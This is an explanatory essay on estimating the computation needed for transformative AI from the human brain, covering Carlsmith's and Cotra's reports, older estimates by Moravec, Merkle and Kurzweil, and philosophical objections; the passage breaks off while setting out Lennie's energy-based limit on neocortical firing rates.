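# The human brain as an existence proof for the computation transformative AI needs

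## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Some forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence start from the human brain as an existence proof, which is an actual case that shows something is possible. A brain can write software, judge a scientific paper and learn a trade with a finite amount of biological machinery. If computer arithmetic can reproduce the results, then some finite amount of arithmetic per second is enough for human-level cognition, and a forecaster can try to estimate how much.

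A detailed version of the argument comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its staff wanted to know when AI might become powerful enough to change the world, because the answer affected where they gave money. Two of them wrote long reports on the question. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimated how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) used an estimate of the brain's computation to work out how much computation it might take to produce a world-changing system by machine learning.

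The argument has four steps:

1. Human brains already perform the cognitive tasks that such a system would have to perform.
2. Some finite number of arithmetic operations per second is enough to match what brains do on those tasks.
3. Researchers can estimate that number, at least roughly, from what neuroscientists know about the brain.
4. A machine with about that much computation, plus a margin for less efficient design, could change the world to the same degree if it also had the right software.

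Carlsmith defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading an English description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. Another is reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as an average reviewer's. Only the result counts, so one can accept the argument without believing that neurons do arithmetic or that a brain resembles a computer inside. Carlsmith takes it as a premise that powerful enough computers can do any cognitive task a brain can do, and focuses on how powerful they must be.

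"The right software" is an important condition in the argument. A fast computer does nothing of interest without a suitable program, and Carlsmith warns repeatedly that the program may be very hard to create.

### Measuring computation

A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a format like scientific notation. Multiplying 3.2 × 10^4 by 1.5 × 10^-2 and then adding 20 takes two FLOP. A machine that repeats this pair of operations a thousand times a second runs at 2,000 FLOP/s (floating point operations per second) and performs 7.2 million FLOP in an hour. FLOP/s is a speed, like kilometres per hour, and FLOP is a total, like kilometres. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a V100, a processor then common in AI work, could reach about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran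 at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and cost about $1 billion.

Besides doing arithmetic fast, a computer has to store information and move it quickly to where the arithmetic happens. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the memory to store the strengths of all the connections, about 10,000 terabytes, and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are ample, so a computer that reaches his FLOP/s figure may still have too little of either to match the brain's performance.

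Running a finished AI system takes far less computation than producing one. Developers today produce most systems by training them. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of speech recognition. The model receives a recording, guesses what the speaker said, and then receives the right answer. It repeats this millions of times while its internal settings shift towards better guesses. Every guess means running the model once, so the more computation a model takes to run, the more it takes to train. ResNet-152, a network that classifies images, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, but its training took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times more. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played about 5 million games of Go during its training.

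Run-time computation here means the FLOP/s that a finished system needs to operate, and training computation means the total FLOP used to produce it. The brain argument is primarily about run-time computation, since it concerns what a working adult brain does each second. The years of learning and the long evolution that produced that brain are a separate matter.

Machines can also run faster or slower than people, so a figure in FLOP/s alone is ambiguous. Cotra therefore measures a machine's run-time computation in FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. A person reads three or four words a second, so for a language model one subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. In its 2022 guide to Cotra's report, the research organisation Epoch AI quotes her example of a model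 that runs on a thousand times the FLOP/s of a brain but processes 3,000 to 4,000 words a second. Such a model uses about as many FLOP per subjective second as a human does.

### What counts as transformative

Open Philanthropy's staff use "transformative AI" for software that affects the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra gave a numerical test, which is that economic growth becomes ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. Her forecast is for the narrower case of a single trained model that would have this effect once people ran many copies of it.

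The definition does not specify what the software is like inside. Cotra told Filan that her colleagues wanted to avoid arguments over whether a machine has feelings, or whether one program or many would do the work. She conceded that this makes the definition less concrete. Artificial general intelligence, the more familiar term, usually means a program that can do everything a human can, at least as well. A transformative system might instead be far better than people at some things and have gaps elsewhere, and Cotra thought it could be somewhat less capable overall.

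Other authors define transformative AI differently. Karnofsky writes of AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future", but it would be hard to judge in any given year whether that had happened. He makes the idea more definite by focusing on systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, which he calls PASTA. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone proposed a less demanding definition in 2019. According to *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk*, they included any AI technology with the potential to lead to broad and "practically irreversible change", and they stressed that AI might have very large effects without reaching human-level cognition.

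The choice of definition matters for the brain argument because the brain is evidence about abilities, and most of these definitions are about effects. Cotra connects the two through what she calls a virtual human, a program that could do the range of work a person can do remotely, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She believes such a program would be transformative if someone built it today, though a less capable one might be too. The brain is a natural standard for Karnofsky's definition, which requires automated science. It may be a poor standard for Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's, because a system well below human level could meet that definition, and a threshold based on the brain would then be too high.

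### Neurons, synapses and spikes

An adult human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and a similar number of other cells. A neuron has a main body, branches called dendrites that mostly receive signals, and a long fibre called an axon that carries signals away. When the voltage across the cell's membrane passes a threshold, a brief electrical pulse, or spike, travels down the axon. The axon ends in many branches, which meet other cells at junctions called synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse can trigger the release of chemicals, which cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the voltage of the next cell, making it more or less likely to fire a spike. Neuroscientists often summarise the strength of this effect as a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and much of learning appears to consist of such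 changes.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimates that the brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or about 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. He calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse". Most estimates of the brain's computation count these events and assign each one a number of FLOP.

### From matching the brain's hardware to estimating the cost of training

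Comparisons of this kind are about half a century old. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he first compared switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits, and estimated that the brain performs about 10^12 operations per second. When he wrote this up in 1974, the computers available to AI researchers ran about a million instructions per second, a millionth of what he thought necessary. People found his figure horribly pessimistic. Moravec himself was more optimistic, and in a 1978 article, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he suggested that electronics could close the gap in ten years and that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade".

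Twenty years later, both the figure and the date had changed. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that the retina does the work of about 10^9 computer instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he put it at 10^14. Extrapolating from past trends, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would reach this power in the 2020s. He thought the arrival of intelligent machines was largely "paced by the growth of computing power". The futurist Ray Kurzweil made similar forecasts, most fully in a 2005 book.

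Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that hardware needs software. Kurzweil gave the subject a chapter, and Moravec argued that computing power was what held the field back at the time. The economist Robin Hanson challenged Moravec on this in an exchange on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). Hanson observed that if progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, one could speed it up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest, and he asked whether Moravec endorsed that. Hanson had identified a gap in the hardware forecast, which didn't explain how more computing power would lead to the right program.

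People kept using the method anyway. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, listed what it required: the price of hardware, how fast that price was falling, how much hardware it takes to do what a brain does, and how much anyone would pay. She used Moravec's figure for the brain. By 2020 a $10,000 processor could match that figure, if one ignores the difference between an instruction and a FLOP, but no one had a program that could do on it what a person can do. Moravec's prediction had held up rather well as a hardware forecast, and the problem was using it to predict when intelligent machines would arrive.

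Cotra told Filan that the older forecasts left out the computation needed to find the right program. Someone with a computer powerful enough to run the equivalent of a human brain would still have to search for that program, and the search may take vastly more computation than running the program afterwards. In machine learning the search is training, and the computation it takes depends partly on the size of the model. Cotra therefore treats the brain estimate as one input to her forecast rather than as the threshold for transformative AI. In her main calculations she multiplies the model's FLOP per subjective second by the number of subjective seconds it must train for, and her central estimates for the total run from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, even the low end of that range amounts to some 30 million subjective years of operation.

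This changed what a brain estimate implies about dates. Cotra told Filan that before her report, people tended to fall into two camps. Some thought that brain-scale hardware was already cheap, so human-level AI could come any day. Others thought that existing methods could never produce it and that it was something like seventy years away. A forecaster who also counts the computation needed for training can believe that the hardware to run such a system exists but that the system itself is one or more decades away, depending on how long the training must be. Carlsmith likewise says that his own result gives no reason by itself to expect human-level AI soon.

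An error in the brain estimate also has a larger effect in Cotra's method than in Moravec's. In Moravec's, a tenfold error moves the predicted date by however long hardware takes to become ten times cheaper. In Cotra's, a model ten times larger takes ten times as much computation to run and also needs more training data, so the estimate of training computation changes by more than a factor of ten.

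### Two figures, ten times apart

Two numbers recur throughout the literature, each the middle of a wide range. The first is the central estimate for the brain, about 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that this is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and puts less than a 10% chance on needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s. The second is Cotra's central estimate of the computation needed to run a transformative model, about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. She sets it ten times higher than her central estimate for the brain, mainly because designed things tend to be less efficient than evolved ones.

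The two figures are easy to mix up. Cotra introduces her main group of hypotheses by saying that a transformative model would use roughly as much computation as the human brain, but then applies the figure that is ten times higher. Karnofsky describes the same model as the size of a human brain in one place and as ten times that size in another. At this level of precision, "roughly" can cover a factor of ten, but the difference still matters if a reader uses the figures in a calculation. Some other authors, both older and more recent, estimate the brain itself at 10^16. A reader who starts from that estimate and applies Cotra's tenfold margin will get 10^17, ten times the figure she intended.

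## What a working brain proves, and what it does not

The figures of 10^15 and 10^16 both rest on the step from a working brain to a finite amount of computer arithmetic. Set out with its premises, that step is as follows:

1. For each cognitive task in question, there is a human brain that performs it.
2. The brain does this by physical processes, and only a finite amount of the detail in those processes affects how well it performs.
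3. A digital computer with enough memory can reproduce the effect of that detail with a finite number of FLOP/s.
4. Therefore some finite number of FLOP/s, call it F, is enough for a computer to perform any one of these tasks as well as a person, if it has the right software.

Carlsmith notes that F has to be enough for "any one of these tasks", but not necessarily for a "superbrain" that matches the best human at everything at once. One person may be a good physicist and another a good novelist, and F only has to be enough to match each of them separately. He also treats human brains as roughly alike. Studies he cites find that neuron counts vary by about 10–50% within a species and that human brain size varies as much as twofold. These differences are small compared with estimates that span several orders of magnitude.

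We can observe that people perform these tasks, but they do so with the help of hands, books and colleagues as well as their brains. The claim that a computer could match this performance concerns physics and mathematics, and some philosophers and mathematicians reject it. Even if every premise is true, the conclusion does not establish how large F is.

### An amount that is enough

Carlsmith compares the problem to that of someone who wants to build a bridge across a river and wonders whether they have enough bricks, when only one such bridge exists. They can count the bricks if that bridge is made of brick, but if it is steel, they have to work out how many bricks would do the job of a given amount of steel. If they become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, the minimum is no higher than that. A better design might need half as many, or a tenth, and studying one bridge does not show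 them how efficient a bridge can be.

An estimate of the brain's computation, such as 10^15 FLOP/s, can mislead in two ways. The conversion from neurons to arithmetic may be wrong, in which case 10^15 FLOP/s might not be enough. Or the conversion may be right, but a more efficient program might need far less.

*Artificial Stupidity* (2020), a paper about holding machines to human level, argues that a machine limited to fewer operations per second than a brain could still exceed human ability, because evolution fitted the brain to particular tasks and its methods may not be the most efficient. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to Cotra's forecast on similar grounds, saying that machines may use computation quite differently from brains.

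Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, gave Carlsmith a reason to think that the minimum computation needed may be close to what the brain uses. He expected that some of the tasks a brain can do use most of its resources and are done by a method close to maximally efficient. No program could do such a task with much less computation than the brain uses. Both conditions are necessary. If a task used only a hundredth of the brain's capacity, a machine could do it with a hundredth of the brain's computation, even if the brain's method were perfectly efficient. A machine could also use less computation on a task that occupied the whole brain if the brain's method were wasteful.

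Carlsmith did not investigate this claim. If it is true, it sets a minimum for a machine that has to do everything a brain does. But a transformative system might be unable to do some of those things, possibly including the tasks on which the brain is hard to beat.

Knowing an amount of computation that is sufficient for transformative AI doesn't give a forecaster an earliest or latest date for it. It could be built before computers reach that amount, because a program that needs less may exist, and it could remain unbuilt long afterward, because people may fail to find any program that works. Knowing the minimum amount would give an earliest date, since nobody could build transformative AI until computers reached it.

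The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how far software can lag behind hardware. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. At a million FLOP/s per neuron, which Carlsmith considers enough for a fairly detailed standard model, simulating all of them would take about 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s. A single V100 GPU is about 300,000 times faster than that. But when he wrote, no one had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.

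### Four meanings of "equivalent to the brain"

Writers often refer to the computation "equivalent" to a human brain. Carlsmith began his project expecting to find an agreed meaning for the term, but came to doubt that there was one. Similarly, no one can say how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge until the person asking explains what they want to know. Carlsmith distinguishes four things people might mean by "equivalent".

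They might mean task performance alone, the smallest number of FLOP/s on which any program could match the brain's results. This is hard to estimate because it depends on the most efficient program possible, and neither brains nor current AI systems show what that program would be like.

They might also require the program to work in something like the way the brain does. Neuroscience then becomes more relevant, but someone has to decide how close the resemblance must be. For example, would a program count if it divided its work between two halves, as the brain's hemispheres do, but used an alien and far more efficient method within each half? Carlsmith raises the same difficulty about the MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor. To play the video game Donkey Kong the way a 6502 does, must a program copy every transistor, only the logic gates, or only the larger units that add numbers? Engineers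 understand the chip completely and still have no single answer. Copying the lowest level also gives odd results, since simulating every transistor in a V100 would take many more FLOP/s than the 10^14 that the V100 itself performs.

Carlsmith nevertheless gives probabilities for how much computation one brain-like model would need. The model has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as the original. His median estimate is about 10^15 FLOP/s. He admits that the choice of model is somewhat arbitrary, and he finds it very plausible that the tasks don't require modelling every neuron and synapse.

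A third possibility is findability, which restricts the question to systems that some specified process could produce, such as a certain kind of training or an engineering effort with given resources. Among these versions, Carlsmith leans towards the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to do the tasks will use, because it bears most directly on when such systems will arrive. Estimating it, however, requires answering difficult questions about which training methods lead to which abilities. Cotra's machine threshold of 10^16 is closest to this meaning, since she told Filan that it was her median for a model that people would have to train in 2020.

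Finally, rating a brain by its operations per second, as manufacturers rate chips, is difficult because "operation" has no general meaning. Brains open and close ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross a cell's membrane, far more often than they send spikes through synapses, and counting one but not the other needs a reason. Carlsmith sees more promise in asking how many FLOP/s it would take to do any useful task that a perfect programmer could make the brain perform. This method gives the right answer for a V100 chip, 10^14 FLOP/s. Applying it to a brain requires a distinction between programming the brain and rebuilding it into something else. Carlsmith thinks it may be possible to draw that distinction but does not attempt it.

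The existence proof bears directly only on task performance. If F is enough computation to perform the tasks, the minimum needed is F or less. Running a brain-like model is one way to estimate F, but the model may use much more computation than the tasks need. The brain's only evidence about findability is that evolution once found such a system by undirected search. The fact that a brain works also doesn't give it a speed rating like the one a manufacturer gives a chip. The claim that "the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s" treats an amount that is probably enough for certain tasks as if it were a measurement of the brain.

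### Whether a computer can do what a brain does

Carlsmith assumes without argument that a powerful enough computer can do what a brain does, though he notes that some people dispute this. The philosopher David Chalmers defends the premise in *The Singularity* (2010) with what he calls the emulation argument. He argues that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that if they do, there will be AI, by which he means artificial intelligence of at least average human level. He concludes that there will be AI before long, unless something such as a disaster or a decision not to proceed prevents it.

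Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of every other bodily organ appear to do. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries. The existence proof assumes less than Chalmers does, because it requires only that emulation is possible, not that anyone will do it. In 2010, Chalmers thought that software was the biggest obstacle to AI and that hardware trends were a poor guide to when it would arrive.

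He argues that emulation is possible because computers can simulate microscopic physical processes to any desired accuracy. *Toward a formal theory for computing machines* (2023) similarly claims that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system whose defining equations are known. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a fixed table of instructions.

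This reasoning supports the claim that F is finite, but F could be enormous. Carlsmith cites a very rough 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that emulating a brain down to the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10^43 FLOP/s, more than 10^25 times the speed of Fugaku. Lowering that estimate to 10^15 requires evidence from neuroscience that almost all of the molecular detail makes no difference to performance. The general argument for emulation can't provide this evidence, because it would be just as sound if F were 10^43.

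### Objections from Gödel's theorems

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in books of 1989 and 1994, argued that no computer could do what a human mathematician does. They relied on theorems Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable and cannot prove its own consistency. A program that prints out theorems is, in effect, a formal system. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) summarises the rest of the argument, insightful people can still intuit that many such systems are consistent, so for almost any given system they know something that it cannot derive.

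The weak point is the claim that people can tell whether a system is consistent. They probably can for a small, familiar system. But a program that matched everything a mathematician does would be immensely complicated, and since mathematicians make mistakes, it might well be inconsistent. A person can show only that if such a program is consistent, then a certain statement is true though the program cannot prove it. Standard formal systems can prove this same conditional about themselves, so it gives the person no advantage.

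*Provability of Consistency* (2026), a preprint in mathematical logic, gives a more radical reply to Lucas and Penrose. It argues that the usual formal statement of consistency is stronger than consistency requires. On this view, Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can verify its own consistency in a different and sufficient sense, so machines have no blind spot that people lack. Logicians may well contest whether this sense is the right one, but the earlier reply does not depend on it.

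The mathematician K. L. Kirkpatrick (2026) restated the objection with an example in *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*. In its simplest form, Kruskal's tree theorem implies that in any infinite sequence of finite trees (branching diagrams), some earlier tree fits inside a later one. According to Kirkpatrick, mathematicians can prove the theorem in set theory, but nobody can prove it within second-order arithmetic, which the paper describes as the logic that computers use. Kirkpatrick concludes that computers cannot construct the proof, although they can check one.

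The concession defeats the argument. A computer that can check proofs in set theory can also generate every possible string of symbols in order of length, check each one, and stop at the first valid proof of Kruskal's theorem. The search would take absurdly long, but it would end. Hardware does not confine a program to one set of axioms, so a programmer can give a computer the axioms of set theory as easily as any others. (The example is also faulty, since full second-order arithmetic proves Kruskal's theorem and only weaker systems fail to.) Gödel's theorems do not concern the hard part of mathematics, which is finding a proof in a reasonable time.

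Kirkpatrick adds that people can step outside a logical system and define a new one. But Gödel's theorems do not prevent a program from writing down new axioms, and people who do so have no guarantee that the axioms are consistent. Kirkpatrick also notes that Alan Turing saw no obstacle in principle to machines as logically powerful as people. In 1939 Turing showed that an infinite sequence of ever stronger systems could prove every true statement of one simple kind, and he conjectured that such a sequence could do the same for a larger class. Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962, and Kirkpatrick concludes that the objection to machine intelligence still stands. But Feferman's result rules out only one way around incompleteness and does not show that people have another.

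Penrose also proposed that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that the brain would still be a mechanical system, and that engineers could build artificial systems to exploit the same processes. This lets him keep his conclusion that there will be AI, but it does not help anyone estimate the FLOP/s required, because such systems would not get their results by floating point arithmetic. His reply to Hubert Dreyfus is more useful for that estimate. Dreyfus denied that the brain follows symbolic rules, but allowed that it might be a mechanical system with processes below the level of symbols, like those in the neural networks that ordinary computers run.

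Even if Penrose is right about the brain's physics, an ordinary computer could in principle do the tasks in question, because they are finite. A reviewer, for example, receives a paper of limited length and has a week to write a report of limited length. Only finitely many such papers are possible, so a computer could look up a good review of each one in a table, with hardly any arithmetic. No one could build that table, and Carlsmith excludes giant look-up tables from his estimates as an unrealistic use of memory. But if the brain exploits some exotic process, a computer with a realistic amount of memory may need vastly more than 10^15 FLOP/s to match it. Penrose's proposal is therefore a reason to be unsure how large F is, and as a basis for estimating F it competes with the ordinary neuroscience of neurons and synapses, which has far more evidence behind it.

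*paradigms for computation*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, criticizes people who learned that no one can automate mathematics completely, wrongly concluded that computers cannot do mathematics, and then predicted that computers would never do various things.

### Why consciousness does not enter

Other critics accept that a computer could behave like a person but deny that it would have a mind. John Searle in 1980 and Ned Block in 1981 argued that an emulation of a brain might lack a mind or intelligence of its own. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (2021) extends this criticism to every kind of computation, arguing that none is capable of understanding, mathematical insight or sensation. But it concedes that engineers can sometimes build a device to do a particular thing without giving it deep understanding.

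The existence proof needs only this concession. Carlsmith excludes consciousness and moral status from what F has to reproduce, because only the result of a task counts. An editor, for example, can use a good review whether or not the reviewer felt anything while writing it. Chalmers stipulates for his argument that intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone, and points out that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

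If consciousness were a non-physical process that changed what the brain does and that no machine could imitate, the second premise would be false. Chalmers calls this perhaps the most important remaining objection. He has some sympathy for dualism, the view that consciousness is something beyond the physical, but he sees little evidence for a version this strong. Even if consciousness helps cause behaviour, he sees little reason to think its contribution would be impossible to emulate, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

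### Bodies, culture and other people

Someone could also accept that a computer can do what a brain does, but object that a brain is the wrong thing to measure. A programmer learned to read from other people, uses languages and tools that thousands of strangers built, and asks colleagues for help. The same brain without an upbringing could not program. On this view, a forecaster who counts the computation in one brain counts only one part of a much larger system.

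Some authors stress the body's role in thought. Kirkpatrick argues that people are closely integrated with their arms and legs, whereas a robot's motors are separate from its processor, and proposes that thought and motion are inseparable at every scale. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026) faults research on general AI for trying to reproduce symbolic reasoning apart from the body. The brain's surroundings can matter as much. Chalmers and Andy Clark described an "extended mind" in 1998, and Chalmers suggests in *The Singularity* that a brain embedded in a sophisticated enough environment could have capacities far beyond its own.

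The best reply is that the computer replaces only the brain, and the rest of the system stays in place. Where a task requires a body, or processing outside the brain, Carlsmith estimates only the FLOP/s needed to replicate the brain's part. If a computer replaces a remote worker, the programming languages, reference books, colleagues and customers are all still there. The computer must process what arrives on the screen and send back what the worker would have typed. Cotra's virtual human is a replacement of this kind. So the role of culture is no reason to think that F is too small to replace one worker.

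The reply does limit F to measuring the computation for one worker, and changing the world economy would take a great many workers. A million copies of Cotra's model at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, working at human speed, would need 10^22 FLOP/s, about 25,000 times the speed of Fugaku. Hardware that can run one transformative model may therefore be available long before there is enough of it to transform the economy.

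The copies would also have to do different jobs. No brain has the skills of a chemist, a lawyer and a software engineer together, and F covers only one such person at a time. If every copy shares the same internal settings, a single model needs the skills of many brains, and the example of one brain does not show that F is enough for that. Developers could instead train a separate model for each job, so that each model, like a brain, would stand in for one kind of specialist. Cotra mentioned this route to Filan as a way transformative change might come sooner than she forecast.

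An AI that could do human work would not necessarily transform the world. About eight billion human brains, with bodies, tools and institutions, have never made the world economy grow as fast as Cotra's test requires, so a working brain is not an example of what she is forecasting. The case that virtual humans would pass the test has to rest on how software differs from people. Its owners can make as many copies as their hardware allows, and they may be able to run it faster than a person thinks. But much of the work in laboratories, in factories and on building sites needs hands, and a program that works only through a screen would depend on people or robots to do it.

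## Counting computation at the synapses

The central figure for the brain, about 10^15 FLOP/s, rests mostly on what Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method. It consists in estimating how much computation it would take to model the brain's parts closely enough to reproduce its performance. A cell can influence the rest of the brain only through the signals it sends, so a model can leave out any process inside the cell that makes no difference to those signals. For the best-studied signals, spikes arriving at synapses, the formula is:

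FLOP/s = number of synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per spike through synapse

Each spike travels to all the synapses at the end of the axon, so the average firing rate, in spikes per neuron per second, is roughly the number of spikes that reach each synapse every second.

Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spike per second, and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through synapse. The lowest and highest values give:

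- Low end: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s
- High end: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

The low end is a tenth of the speed of one V100 processor, and the high end is about a quarter of Fugaku's. Values near the middle of each range, such as 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP, give about 10^15 FLOP/s. The FLOP input accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude between the low and high ends, and nobody can find it by counting anything in a brain.

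### The number of synapses

Synapses are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so anatomists need an electron microscope to see them, and in human tissue they start to decay shortly after death. Anatomists therefore have to estimate the total for the whole brain from the density in samples. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) uses a density of 7 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre for the human neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and reports that estimates agree fairly well, at 6 to 8 × 10^8. The neocortex covers about 190,000 square millimetres and is about 2.5 millimetres thick. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3 × 10^14 synapses for the neocortex alone, which is within Carlsmith's range.

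The volume is less certain than the density. Measurements of cortical area range from about 160,000 to 250,000 square millimetres, partly because it varies from person to person, and one researcher using other methods on a single brain found about twice Lennie's volume. Even so, the number of synapses seems unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of a few. The other two inputs are much less certain.

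### Why one addition might be enough

Suppose a spike's only important effect at a synapse is to change the receiving cell's voltage by the synaptic weight. A program can represent this by adding the weight to a running total, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith got this simple model from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

A spike either happens or doesn't, so a program that handles each spike separately only has to add the synapse's weight to the total, which takes one FLOP. Artificial neural networks use two FLOP per connection because each unit passes on a number that resembles a firing rate, and the computer multiplies it by a weight before adding it to the total. But a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so a model based on rates might need less than one FLOP per spike. If a neuron fires ten times in a second, a program that adds the weight at every spike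 performs ten additions for each synapse, while a program that works with the rate can do one multiplication and one addition for the whole second.

The numbers in these additions don't have to be very precise. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers. Neuroscientists cited by Carlsmith put the resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits, and the information in a synapse's strength at 4.7 bits or more, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Others think some synapses have as few as two distinguishable strengths. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough. Precision affects comparisons with computer chips because chips do more operations per joule when the numbers are shorter. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists peak figures for Nvidia's B200 processor of about 4 × 10^12 operations per joule at 16 bits and 2 × 10^13 at 8 bits.

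The formula also assumes that a synapse requires no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at regular intervals, often every millisecond. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that means 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, each of which may take several FLOP. Carlsmith treats the extra work as a result of how simulators are built, since some already compute synapses only when a spike arrives. He allows that his figures could be a few orders of magnitude too low if the assumption is wrong.

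### Where the allowance of 100 comes from

Modeling a spike's effect as a single addition treats it as an instant jump in voltage. In a real synapse, channels in the receiving cell open and then close, so current flows in for a while and fades. The timing can matter because spikes that arrive together may make a neuron fire when the same spikes spread further apart would not. In 2010, Sarpeshkar treated this gradual response as central to what a synapse computes. He described it as a 20-millisecond filter and assumed that it takes at least 40 FLOP per spike.

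Carlsmith isn't sure exactly what Sarpeshkar had in mind, but thinks the shape of the response could plausibly affect performance. Two of the experts he consulted thought that a model could summarise this shape fairly easily or leave it out. He sets his upper figure at 100 to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave room for anything else he may have missed.

The cushion might have to cover randomness in neurotransmitter release. A spike doesn't always trigger release, and the probability that it does ranges from below 0.1 at some axon terminals to above 0.9 at others. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that a program could imitate this with little computation by drawing from a simple probability distribution. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways. Many neural network models work without it, but that doesn't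 show that the brain could.

Sarpeshkar's own total was much higher than most of Carlsmith's range. He multiplied 240 trillion synapses by 5 spikes per second and got more than 10^15 synaptic operations per second. At 40 FLOP each, the filtering alone takes about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Adding learning and the computation that determines whether neurons fire brought his lower bound to 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Much of the disagreement is about how often neurons fire, since at Carlsmith's firing rates the same filtering would take only 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

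### The origin of 10^16 as a figure for the brain

The same input explains most of the older figure of 10^16. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle gave a simple version of the estimate, multiplying roughly 10^15 synapses by about 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second.

Merkle mentioned this only as one of several estimates, and his main calculation gave a lower number. In an insulated axon, a nerve impulse jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart. He calculated that each jump uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules. He assumed that 10 of the brain's roughly 25 watts go to useful computation, which is enough for at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

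He then needed to know how many synapses an impulse meets per millimetre. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in sequence, with a delay of one millisecond at each. In that time it probably travels about 100 millimetres, so he counted each jump as about one synapse operation. This measure of synapse spacing is very rough, but it put the upper limit at a fifth of his first figure. An estimate based on the retina was lower still, and Merkle concluded that the brain performs between 10^13 operations per second and 10^16, the figure that other writers repeat.

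Ray Kurzweil reached a similar total from different inputs. In his 1999 book he took 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each, or 10^14 connections in total, and assumed that each connection performs 200 calculations per second. The product is 2 × 10^16, which he gave as "20 million billion calculations per second" in *The Singularity*, on the website Edge. In 2005 he explained the rate of 200 per second by the five milliseconds a connection needs to reset before it can act again, and rounded the total to about 10^16. He also told Computerwoche that this rounded figure would be enough to emulate every region of the brain.

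A reset time limits how often a connection can act, but it doesn't show how often the connection does act. Kurzweil's calculation treats every neuron as always firing as fast as it can. He used a tenth as many synapses as Merkle and twenty times the rate, and the two differences happened to nearly cancel.

### How many spikes the brain can afford

Spikes use energy, and the brain's supply is limited. Lennie used this to estimate how often neurons in the human neocortex can fire on average. He counted energy in molecules of ATP, which cells use as fuel:

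1. Brain scans show how much glucose the neocortex consumes. For a neocortex of 475 grams, this amounts to 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP per minute.
2. About half of that, 1.7 × 10^21, powers the pumps that move sodium and potassium ions back across cell membranes. Experimenters can measure this share by disabling the pumps with a drug and seeing how far energy use falls.
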